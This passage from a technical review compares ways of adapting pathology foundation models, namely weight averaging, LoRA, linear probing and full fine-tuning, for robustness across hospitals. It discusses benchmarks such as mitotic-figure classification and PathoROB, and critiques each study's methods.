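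Averaging with a linearly probed model adds little compute to LP-FT and rarely hurt performance on these patches, but it was not a reliable substitute for keeping the encoder frozen when labels were few.

### Tests on other medical images

Almost no studies have tested weight interpolation on an encoder pretrained on medical images, fine-tuned at one hospital and evaluated at another, which is the setting most relevant to this report. The closest studies each differ from it in some way.

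In *T3*, Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP separately on four small public medical datasets. They tested each fine-tuned model on held-out images from the same dataset, on artificially degraded versions of those images, and on a second dataset. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of pretrained CLIP, the fine-tuned model and a fixed average of their weights, which the study lists as "model souping".

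| Images | Test set | Pretrained CLIP | Fine-tuned | Fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Same dataset | 16.2 | 98.7 | 24.2 |
| Blood cells | Second dataset | 13.7 | 31.2 | 7.3 |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sectional scans) | Same dataset | 23.9 | 83.9 | 64.4 |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sectional scans) | Second dataset | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Breast | Same dataset | 59.0 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Breast | Second dataset | 46.2 | 54.6 | 46.2 |
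| Retinal photographs | Same dataset | 43.5 | 58.8 | 44.0 |
| Retinal photographs | Second dataset | 78.3 | 39.1 | 79.1 |

The blood-cell result matches the one from Camelyon17. Pretrained CLIP could not do the task, and averaging its weights with those of an excellent fine-tuned classifier ruined the classifier's performance.

Retinal photographs are an apparent exception, but the doubling of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the second dataset after averaging may not reflect robustness. Pretrained CLIP scored exactly 43.5% on the first dataset's clean, noisy and pixelated images. A model that predicted the same class for nearly every image would produce this pattern, and its score would reflect how common that class is. The 78.3% on the second dataset may have the same cause, in which case the model's predictions did not depend on what the images showed.

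Imam and colleagues proposed setting α separately for each image or batch by comparing the two models' predictions. The more the predictions differ, the more weight the fine-tuned model gets, and a model that is extremely confident gets extra weight. Averaged over the second datasets and the degraded images, the batch version scored 58.2%, against 55.0% for the fine-tuned model and 41.8% for the fixed average. Nearly all of the 3.2-point gain over the fine-tuned model came from the retinal photographs. On the other three kinds of image, the batch version and the fine-tuned model scored within 0.4 points of each other.

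The second datasets are also weak stand-ins for a new hospital. The blood-cell and OCT sets appear to draw on the same public image collections as the training data. The breast task moves from ultrasound to mammography, which changes the imaging technique, not the site.

Averaging has a better starting point in segmentation, because the pretrained model can already do a version of the task. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), pretrained on everyday photographs, outlines whatever object the user marks with a point or a box. In *MedSAMix*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) combined SAM with MedSAM and MedicoSAM, two versions that other groups had fine-tuned on medical images, and tested the results on 25 tasks. Average Dice was 70.8% for SAM, 63.3% for MedSAM and 73.0% for MedicoSAM. A plain weighted average reached 74.0%.

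Searching for the best way to merge each group of layers raised Dice to 79.6% with a separate search for each task, and to 77.3% with one search across eight tasks. However, the searches used labelled images from a fifth of each dataset, and the tests used the rest. A hospital with some labels from the new site could do the same, but the gain is weak evidence of what a site without labels could expect. For such a site, the one-point gain from the plain average is more relevant, and it is small.

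Medical researchers have studied soups more, though still not much. Yang and colleagues cite 2022 work reporting that soups improved skin-cancer classifiers, and *FissionFusion* (2024), which averages medical models in stages, notes that few groups had tried soups on medical data. *Med-LEGO* (2025) merges chest X-ray models adapted with LoRA, but it aims to cover several diagnostic tasks with one model, and its chest X-ray comparison uses data from the same sources as the training images.

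Enda and colleagues could easily run a proper test of weight averaging with UNI and the Vienna slides. They would need to train a head on frozen UNI, fine-tune from that head, and score the averaged models at several values of α on the same 698 cases.

### Editing a single fine-tuned model

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of averaging on everyday images. A CLIP-style model fine-tuned on one set of bird photographs scored 71.6% on a held-out bird set. Averaging its weights with the pretrained model's at α = 0.5 raised this to 82.3%, while accuracy on the set used for fine-tuning stayed level (91.1% before averaging and 91.5% after). The experiment covers one model and one run, but it suggests that fine-tuning had masked the older ability without erasing it.

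WiSE-FT shrinks every change that fine-tuning made by the same proportion. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) proposed MonoSoup, which treats strong and weak changes differently. For each layer, MonoSoup subtracts the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and uses singular value decomposition to split the difference into patterns of change, each with a strength σ. It then divides these patterns into a strong group and a weak group and rescales each group separately.

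The weak group gets the weight λ = ρ + (1 − ρ)c, and the strong group gets 1 − λ. Here ρ is the squared ratio of the largest σ in the weak group to the largest σ overall, and c² is the weak group's share of the sum of all the σ². For example, if a layer has one strong pattern of change with σ = 10 and three weak ones with σ = 1, then ρ = 0.01, c = √(3/103) = 0.17 and λ = 0.18, so the layer keeps 82% of the strong change and 18% of the weak ones. When the σ values are more even, λ rises and the layer keeps more of the weak changes. The calculation needs no images or labels, which would suit a hospital that cannot see the other site's data.

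The researchers tested MonoSoup on 70 of the fine-tuned models from the original soup experiment, and it improved accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets for all of them. The model that was worst on those sets rose from 36.7% to 42.8% and gained 1.5 points on ImageNet itself. The model with the best ImageNet score rose from 48.0% to 48.9% on the shifted sets. Using a MonoSoup model as the fine-tuned model in WiSE-FT gave a better trade-off between accuracy on familiar and shifted images than WiSE-FT alone.

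The starting model scored 46.2% on the shifted sets before fine-tuning, so MonoSoup reduced the worst model's drop from 9.5 points to 3.4. The two rescaling weights add up to 1, so MonoSoup shrinks every change from fine-tuning and always moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. It therefore probably also requires that the pretrained weights already suit the task. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it on photographs and language tasks, not on medical images.

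## Dividing cells: LoRA against linear probing

Weight interpolation shrinks the changes that fine-tuning has already made, whereas LoRA restricts them during training. Two studies from 2025 tested LoRA on mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Pathologists count them to grade tumours because aggressive tumours usually have more of them. In both studies, LoRA did much better than linear probing on data like that used in training and on unfamiliar data, whereas full fine-tuning made UNI worse on data from Vienna.

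### How LoRA changes a layer

Most of the weights in a vision transformer such as UNI sit in matrices. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a list of n numbers, x, into a list of m numbers, Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a trainable correction, so the layer's output becomes

h = Wx + γBAx

A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces the input to r numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The rank, r, therefore limits how many input patterns can affect the correction.

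One of UNI's matrices has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B have 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 weights each. Together they have 32,768, which is 3.1% of the number in the original matrix, and this share is proportional to the rank.

A starts at random values and B at zero, so their product is zero and the adapted encoder produces exactly the pretrained features before training. After training, a developer can add γBA to W, and the adapted encoder then takes no more compute to run than the pretrained one.

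LoRA's small correction might protect the pretrained features because it has less room to memorise the quirks of one hospital's images. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) of Vision Foundation Models for Atypical Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), an entry to a mitosis competition, gives this as its reason for choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning. But LoRA's rank limits only the number of patterns that change, and a single pattern may be enough to pick up a hospital's shade of stain. Nothing in the method steers the correction towards patterns that are useful at other hospitals.

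LoRA can also change features in directions that the training images don't cover, whereas full fine-tuning did not in the two-input example with b = (1, 1). LoRA freezes b and adds B × (a₁, a₂), with B starting at zero. Suppose γ = 1, the head v starts at zero and a₁ starts at 1. Training never changes a₂, because x₂ is zero in the training image, but B multiplies a₂ as well as a₁.

| Method | Final v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Training image (truth 1) | External patient (truth 1) |
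|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| LoRA, a₂ starts at 1 | 0.781 | 1.281 | 1.271 | 1 | 0.992 |
| LoRA, a₂ starts at −1 | 0.781 | 1.281 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.569 |

The external prediction is nearly right or badly wrong depending on the sign of a random number. This layer is so small that a rank of 1 doesn't restrict it, and in a real layer the effects of many random numbers partly cancel. Still, the example is a reason to measure LoRA's effect at other sites rather than assume that it preserves features.

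### The mitotic-figure benchmark

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probing with rank-16 LoRA on six pathology models. Each model had to decide whether the cell at the centre of a small image was dividing or only looked as if it was, as some dying cells do. The paper also compared these models with several fully fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50.

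The comparison used two datasets. CCMCT has 72,845 labelled cells on 32 slides of one type of skin tumour in dogs, all scanned on one scanner. MIDOG 2022 has 20,552 labelled cells in 354 images, which cover five tumour types from people and dogs and come from several laboratories and four scanners.

The first experiment varied the amount of training data. These are the AUROCs on held-out CCMCT cases for three of the six models, averaged over five runs. One per cent of the data is several hundred labelled cells.

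| Model | Method | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Linear probing | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| UNI | LoRA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Virchow2 | Linear probing | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Virchow2 | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| H-optimus-0 | Linear probing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| H-optimus-0 | LoRA | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Full fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

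With LoRA, H-optimus-0 did almost as well on a tenth of the labels as on all of them. The fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 beat every linear probe at all three training-set sizes, even though the pathology models are larger and were trained on far more tissue.

LoRA was less dependable for the other models. With all the labels, Virchow averaged 0.84 under both methods, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.09 for LoRA and close to zero for linear probing. A hospital that ran LoRA only once could get a model much worse than average.

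In the published tables, the ResNet-50 and all the linear probes have the same scores on MIDOG 2022 as on CCMCT, to two decimals, at every training size. One set is almost certainly a copy of the other, but it isn't clear which. LoRA still beats linear probing for the three pathology models above, whichever dataset the probe scores belong to, because their LoRA scores on MIDOG 2022 (0.82, 0.88 and about 0.9 for H-optimus-0) were similar to those on CCMCT.

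### Training on one tumour type, testing on four others

The second experiment bears more directly on robustness. Ammeling and colleagues trained on each of the five MIDOG 2022 tumour types in turn, and each time tested on held-out images of that type and on the other four types. The AUROCs below are averages over the five training types.

| Model | Linear probing, internal | Linear probing, external | LoRA, internal | LoRA, external |
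|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| UNI | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Virchow | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

LoRA raised external AUROC by 0.15 to 0.22 for all six models. It also reduced the drop, from 0.13 to 0.02 for H-optimus-0 and from 0.12 to 0.06 for UNI. None of the six showed erosion on average.

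Full fine-tuning didn't lower external scores either, although the evidence comes only from networks pretrained on ImageNet. With a frozen encoder, ResNet-50 scored 0.63 internally and 0.53 externally, which is close to guessing. After full fine-tuning, it scored 0.87 and 0.74. Full fine-tuning also raised the external score of a larger network, ViT-H, from 0.56 to 0.75.

Internal scores again predicted external scores poorly. The fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 and UNI with LoRA scored almost the same internally (0.87 and 0.86), but UNI scored higher on the other tumour types (0.80 against 0.74).

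The external images differ from the training images in tumour type and usually in species, laboratory or scanner too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a new scanner. The shift would probably be smaller between two hospitals that treat the same tumours. Performance also depended on the training data, and every model did worst when trained on human neuroendocrine tumours or on canine lung cancer.

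Part of LoRA's lead may come from differences in the training images. Ammeling and colleagues randomly altered the images, including their colours, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but trained the linear probes on features from unaltered images. Similar random changes greatly improved external accuracy in the *MorphGen* experiments. A fairer test would train the linear probes on features from altered images too. I expect LoRA would stay ahead, because linear probing was also well behind on internal images, but the external gap could shrink considerably.

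### Atypical mitoses

Some mitotic figures (dividing cells) are atypical, meaning that the division is going wrong, for instance because the chromosomes separate unevenly. Telling these from normal ones is harder than finding mitotic figures. Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis*, trained models for this task on one dataset and tested them on two others.

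The training dataset, AMi-Br, has 3,720 mitotic figures from human breast cancer, 22.4% of them atypical. Three experts labelled each one, and all three agreed in 78.2% of cases. About a fifth of the dataset served as the internal test set. The external datasets were:

- AtNorM-Br, with 746 mitotic figures from 179 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, 17.2% of them atypical. A single expert labelled them.
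- AtNorM-MD, with 2,107 mitotic figures from six other tumour types in people and dogs, 10.4% of them atypical. Five experts voted on each label.

The researchers compared linear probing with LoRA, this time with a rank of 8, on seven pathology models. They also fully fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Method | AMi-Br (internal) | AtNorM-Br (external) | AtNorM-MD (external) |
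|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Linear probing | 63.4 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| UNI | LoRA | 79.5 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Virchow | Linear probing | 60.3 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Virchow | LoRA | 78.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Virchow2 | Linear probing | 60.9 | 62.4 | 56.9 |
| Virchow2 | LoRA | 81.4 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| H-optimus-0 | Linear probing | 63.2 | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| H-optimus-0 | LoRA | 78.5 | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Swin Transformer (ImageNet) | Full fine-tuning | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
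| ViT (ImageNet) | Full fine-tuning | 79.0 | 77.9 | 74.9 |

LoRA beat linear probing for all seven models on both external datasets, by between 6.8 and 20.8 points. LoRA also had higher AUROC. On AtNorM-MD, for example, UNI's AUROC was 0.59 with linear probing and 0.82 with LoRA.

The reported p-value on AtNorM-MD, 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹, is the smallest the statistical test can give for 35 pairs (seven models times five training runs), so LoRA must have beaten linear probing in every pair. The pairs share test images and much of their training data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, but the result doesn't depend on one or two models.

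UNI's results follow the pattern of case A in the invented table. From AMi-Br to AtNorM-Br, the LoRA version lost 7.7 points while the frozen one gained 0.7, but the LoRA version still scored 7.8 points higher on the external images.

LoRA did not outperform full fine-tuning on either external dataset. The best of the three fully fine-tuned networks was slightly ahead of the best LoRA model on both (77.9% against 77.0%, and 77.2% against 77.1%), but these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. Tests comparing the two groups as a whole found no significant difference on any dataset. In the mitotic-figure benchmark, however, LoRA on the best pathology models beat the fully fine-tuned networks by more than 0.1 in external AUROC.

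One possible reason is that AMi-Br combines images from two earlier competitions, so its training images are more varied than those of most single tumour types in MIDOG 2022 and give a fully fine-tuned network less opportunity to specialise. The studies also used different networks and LoRA ranks, and the rank can affect the results. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the studies aren't independent.

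### Why the frozen features did so badly

A linear head on UNI's frozen features reached a macro recall of 0.88 on five tumour types in the Hokkaido slides. On atypical mitoses, a two-class task, it reached 63% on its internal test set. When linear probing is that weak on internal data, fine-tuning has little external performance to erode, and the distortion theory's assumption that the pretrained features are good doesn't hold.

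Part of the explanation is that dividing cells are small. In *MiTHras* (Vuong, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a pathologist measured 445 mitotic figures, and 82% fitted in a box of 50 by 50 pixels. A box that size covers about 5% of the 224-by-224 image that Ammeling and colleagues gave their models. Linear probing usually works from one list of features that summarises the whole image, and that summary can easily leave out the detail of one cell. A brain tumour, by contrast, tends to fill the whole patch.

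Banerjee and colleagues offer another explanation, that many of the models were not pretrained on high-magnification tissue images. This doesn't fit the results very well, because Virchow and Virchow2 both had an external AUROC of 0.66 with linear probing in the mitotic-figure benchmark, although only Virchow2's pretraining included the benchmark's high magnification.

The frozen encoders may contain the necessary information in a form that a linear head on a summary of the image can't use. In *Beyond Classification*, Banerjee, Teimoury and colleagues (2026) kept the features that an encoder computes for each small square of the image and trained a larger detection network on them, with the encoder still frozen. The training images came from seven tumour types, and the external cohort was 71 breast cancers from another collection, TUPAC16. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds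 most of the mitotic figures and raises few false alarms.

| Model, with the same type of detector | Internal F1 | External F1 |
|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0, frozen | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| UNI, frozen | 0.661 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), frozen | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), fully fine-tuned | 0.792 | 0.719 |

Frozen H-optimus-0 scored below the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 on internal data and slightly above it on the external cohort. The external confidence intervals overlap, and the ResNet-50 was slightly ahead on a second external measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. Still, the frozen model was competitive, which a linear probe on mitotic figures never was. A hospital whose linear probe does badly may therefore find it worth trying a larger head that uses the features of each part of the image before updating the encoder. That wouldn't have been enough for UNI with this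 detector, and UNI's best external score with any of the three detectors was only 0.628.

### The missing comparison

Neither of the 2025 studies fully fine-tuned a pathology model. Their full fine-tuning results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether LoRA protected the pathology features or whether any method that updated the encoder would have done as well. The closest comparison in the benchmark uses ViT-S, a small general-purpose transformer. A version pretrained with the DINOv3 method and adapted with LoRA had an external AUROC of 0.75, and a fully fine-tuned ViT-S had 0.76. That suggests H-optimus-0 and Virchow2 owe their high external scores at least as much to their pretraining as to LoRA.

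*MiTHras* fills part of the gap. Vuong and colleagues trained UNI, among other encoders, on MIDOG 2022 with both linear probing and full fine-tuning, then tested it on tumour types absent from the training set. On canine soft-tissue sarcoma and human melanoma, UNI's F1 was 0.837 with full fine-tuning and 0.364 with linear probing. On three cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the scores were 0.776 and 0.445, respectively.

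Those differences are suspiciously large. In the first test set, 42% of the cells are mitotic figures, so a model that labelled every cell as mitotic would have an F1 of about 0.60. Frozen UNI scored much lower, and its score varied widely between the three training runs (standard deviation 0.215). Linear probing on UNI worked reasonably well in Ammeling and colleagues' benchmark, so the fault is probably in how the head was trained rather than in UNI's features.

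The full fine-tuning also gave each layer a learning rate 25% lower than that of the layer above it, so in a network with UNI's 24 blocks the earliest layers trained at roughly a thousandth of the top rate. That is close to freezing them, and freezing helped on the lymph-node patches. The training images covered five tumour types, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after training on one.

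A decisive experiment would train UNI or H-optimus-0 on a single MIDOG 2022 tumour type in four ways: linear probing, LoRA, LP-FT and full fine-tuning. Each would need the same random image alterations and its own learning-rate search. The images and Ammeling and colleagues' code are public, so the experiment would mainly require computing time.

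## When pretrained features already encode the hospital

The distortion theory assumes that the pretrained features are good. On mitotic figures, that assumption failed because the features summarised a single cell badly. It can also fail when the features depend more on the hospital than on the disease. Freezing the encoder then preserves this site signature, while some kinds of fine-tuning can reduce it.

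### Neighbours from the same hospital

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared the features of ten pathology models on 2,000 patches, which covered five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

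They also traced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar features. Its errors come from neighbours whose label differs from the patch's true label. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

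Researchers at BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin, and the company Aignostics built on this work with PathoROB, a public benchmark of about 100,000 patches covering 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. Its main score is the robustness index, which works as follows:

1. Take one patch, such as tumour tissue from hospital A, and find the k patches from other slides whose features are most similar.
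2. Count the neighbours that show the same tissue class but come from a different hospital (SO).
3. Count the neighbours that show a different class but come from the same hospital (OS).
4. Add up both counts over all patches and calculate SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose the patch has 11 neighbours: seven tumour patches from hospital A, three normal patches from A and one tumour patch from B. The seven don't count, because they match on both tissue and hospital and so can't show which of the two made them similar. The patch adds 1 to SO and 3 to OS, and on its own would score 0.25. An index of 1 means that all the informative neighbours match on tissue, and 0 means that they all match on hospital. (de Jong and colleagues used a different formula, a ratio that can exceed 1, so their scores are not comparable with PathoROB's.)

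Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculated the index for 20 pathology encoders. These are some of their results on PathoROB's lymph-node patches, with the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers in per cent.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Which hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 |
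| H-optimus-0 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 0.659 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9 | 99.0 | 0.375 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.108 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 |

Every encoder contains a lot of information about both the tissue and the hospital, and the index reflects which is stronger. DINOv2-B, trained on everyday photographs, scores far above UNI on the index even though it is worse at recognising tumours, so a high index alone is no reason to choose an encoder.

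UNI's score can be reconciled with the external AUROC of 0.994 that its linear probes averaged in Koyun's benchmark, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an encoder produces two features. The first is 0 for every patch from hospital A and 10 for every patch from hospital B. The second is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue. Each patch's informative neighbours all come from its own hospital, so the index is 0. But if a linear head starts with zero weights and trains only on patches from A, its weight on the first feature stays at 0 because that feature is 0 in every training patch. The head therefore relies on the second feature and classifies every patch from B correctly.

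Now suppose that all the training tumours come from A and all the normal tissue from B. The hospital feature separates the two groups ten times more widely than the tumour feature, and the head gives it ten times the weight. The head then classifies a tumour from B as normal. BIFOLD describes a real case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

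Grisi and colleagues found the same dependence on the training data. They trained linear heads on frozen features while raising the correlation between hospital and tissue class in the training set from none to complete. To score the encoders, they used their own measure, which compares distances instead of counting neighbours. For each patch it is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches with different tissue from the same hospital. Positive values mean that tissue matters more. Encoders with higher typical values lost less accuracy as the correlation rose. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test patches came from the training hospitals, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones.

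UNI also looks less extreme on Grisi and colleagues' new measure. Only 9.6% of its lymph-node patches had any neighbour that counted towards the robustness index, and the index excludes the other patches. The new measure scores every patch, and UNI's median was −0.03, close to an even balance, compared with 0.20 for Virchow2 and −0.21 for Phikon-v2. Even Virchow2 scored zero or below on 13% of its patches.

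### Training an encoder to ignore stain and scanner

Two studies from 2026 tried to repair the features by further training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* clustered Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals without using labels, then compared the clusters with the true hospitals and tissue classes. It measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. After further training, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with the presence of metastasis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Part of the original grouping came from the scanner, since the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cloud. None of the five hospitals contributed to the further training, so the improvement carried over to new sites.

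It is hard to say what caused the improvement, because the preprint describes the method as light and label-free but specifies neither the training images nor the objective. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* criticizes these omissions and gives the full recipe for a second method, SPECTRA.

SPECTRA's training images come from PLISM, a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue. Its makers cut thin neighbouring sections from the same tissue, stained them with 13 protocols and scanned each on seven scanners, which gave 91 versions. Software aligned the versions, so each of 16,278 locations has a matching image in all of them. SPECTRA was trained on 50 versions, with two scanners and three stains held back for testing.

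Each training step uses two versions and 900 locations. For every image in one version, the encoder must produce features that pick out the same location among the 900 images of the other version. Leaving out a reweighting of some candidates, which made little difference to the index, the loss for one image is

−log [ exp(s⁺/0.07) / Σ exp(s/0.07) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the image's features and those of the correct match, and the sum runs over all 900 candidates. With only two candidates, a similarity of 0.8 for the correct one and 0.7 for the wrong one would give the correct match 81% of the total and a loss of 0.21.

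All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so features of the tissue can help to choose between them, but features that only encode the stain or scanner can't. The training therefore rewards features that stay the same when the stain changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning on one hospital's labels has nothing like this, because the department has no second version of its tissue. Results from these two methods are therefore evidence that updating an encoder can make it more robust, but not that fine-tuning on single-site labels will.

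The table compares the robustness index, averaged over three datasets, before and after each method. The starting scores are from the SPECTRA study, and the other study's differ by at most 0.011.

| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After the undisclosed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h (a successor to UNI) | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
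| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

The weakest encoder gained the most, and the others ended close to 0.9 under SPECTRA. But SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so their gains on that index are biased upward. Every model they kept came from the first 200 of 500 training steps.

Results also improved, though by less, on benchmarks that weren't used to make that choice. On 38 slide-classification tasks, with new heads on the frozen features, SPECTRA raised the average AUROC of each of the seven encoders by 0.009 to 0.038. Those tasks don't measure transfer between hospitals.

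On a dataset that covers 32 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, however, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average across those 20. Site signatures may have raised the original features' scores, since each site code in that archive belongs to a single type of cancer. SPECTRA may also have removed useful information about the tissue. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Calibration also worsened on average for four of the seven encoders, including UNI2-h.

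The other study reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, and its averages support this, with small exceptions. H0-mini, a smaller encoder, did slightly worse on one group of benchmarks, and GenBio-PathFM's average correlation on gene-expression prediction fell by 0.002.

The same researchers found that in the original H-optimus-0, features that could match the same tissue across scanners appeared only in the last few blocks. After further training, they appeared about eight blocks earlier. The researchers conclude that correcting the final features without changing the encoder can't remove the whole scanner effect. BIFOLD also reports that corrections applied to frozen features substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but don't eliminate them. These corrections need much less computation than retraining, though, so a hospital with a poor encoder could try them first.

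Matched scans may not be essential for reducing dataset-specific information in the features. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) found fewer signs of such information after training a variant of LoRA with strong random changes to the images (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested what happens when the training labels themselves encourage a model to use the site signature. They used patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas to classify types of lung cancer and types of kidney cancer, and divided the institutions in three ways:

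- New institutions: the training and test patches come from different institutions. This is the usual external test.
- Confounded training: each training institution supplies patches of only one cancer type, so the site signature predicts the diagnosis. The test patches come from other institutions.
- Reversed: the training set is built as in confounded training, but the test patches come from the same institutions with the diagnoses swapped. An institution that supplied only the first cancer type for training supplies only the second for testing.

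A model that relies entirely on the site signature would get every answer wrong in the reversed setting. The researchers compared the accuracy of a classifier on UNI's frozen features with that of UNI adapted through LoRA on the diagnostic labels.

| Setting | Lung, frozen | Lung, LoRA | Kidney, frozen | Kidney, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New institutions | 84.8 | 86.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| Confounded training | 81.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 87.6 |
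| Reversed | 44.6 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 84.5 |

LoRA helped in all six comparisons, and it helped most where the frozen features did worst. With new institutions, the case closest to ordinary practice, it added only 1.5 points for lung and 0.7 for kidney. Lin and colleagues don't report the LoRA rank or how much the scores varied between runs, so gains that small could be noise.

The 21-point gain for lung in the reversed setting probably also overstates LoRA's benefit. Frozen UNI scored only 74.1% on the same patches with the institutions mixed normally, while two other encoders, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, scored 90.1% and 88.6%. Something seems to have gone wrong in training UNI's classifier there, which would make the score LoRA is compared with too low. The kidney result does not have this problem, because frozen UNI scored 94.4% with normal mixing and 72.2% in the reversed setting.

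It is surprising that LoRA helped here, because when site and diagnosis coincide, features of the site predict the training labels as well as features of the tumour do, and LoRA could have strengthened either. Lin and colleagues argue that training on diagnostic labels pushes an encoder towards features of the disease. As evidence, they trained two small networks on the same images, one by self-supervision and one on cancer-type labels. Classifiers identified the institution of lung patches 79% of the time from the self-supervised features and 68% of the time from the label-trained features.

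That doesn't fully explain the result, because the labels in the second network's training were not tied to institutions by design. A more likely reason is that each cancer type came from several institutions, each with its own signature. A model has to learn a separate cue for every institution to use the signatures, whereas the tumour's appearance is a single cue that works for all of them. If so, LoRA would help much less when each diagnosis comes from just one institution. Lin and colleagues didn't test this or run full fine-tuning.

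Starting from a better encoder helped about as much as LoRA. Lin and colleagues trained whole-slide classifiers on frozen features from CONCH, a pathology model that learned from images paired with text. In the reversed setting, CONCH scored 90.2% for lung and 84.4% for kidney, compared with 79.6% and 69.2% for UNI. With normal mixing, the two models were within two percentage points. Adjusting the stain colours to a common standard was less reliable. On kidney patches in the reversed setting, it raised frozen Virchow's accuracy from 52.6% to 57.2% but lowered UNI's from 72.2% to 58.9%.

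### KimiaNet at held-out hospitals

*Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* (Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing when the training data came from several hospitals. The researchers took about 3,000 lymph-node patches from each of the five Dutch hospitals, then trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, holding out each hospital in turn. Half the patches from each hospital showed tumour, so the hospital did not predict the label. KimiaNet is a convolutional network pretrained on cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. External accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

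| Held-out hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 97.6 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 95.6 | 80.6 | 91.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.8 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Linear probing, altered images | 96.8 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 93.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, altered images | 99.2 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

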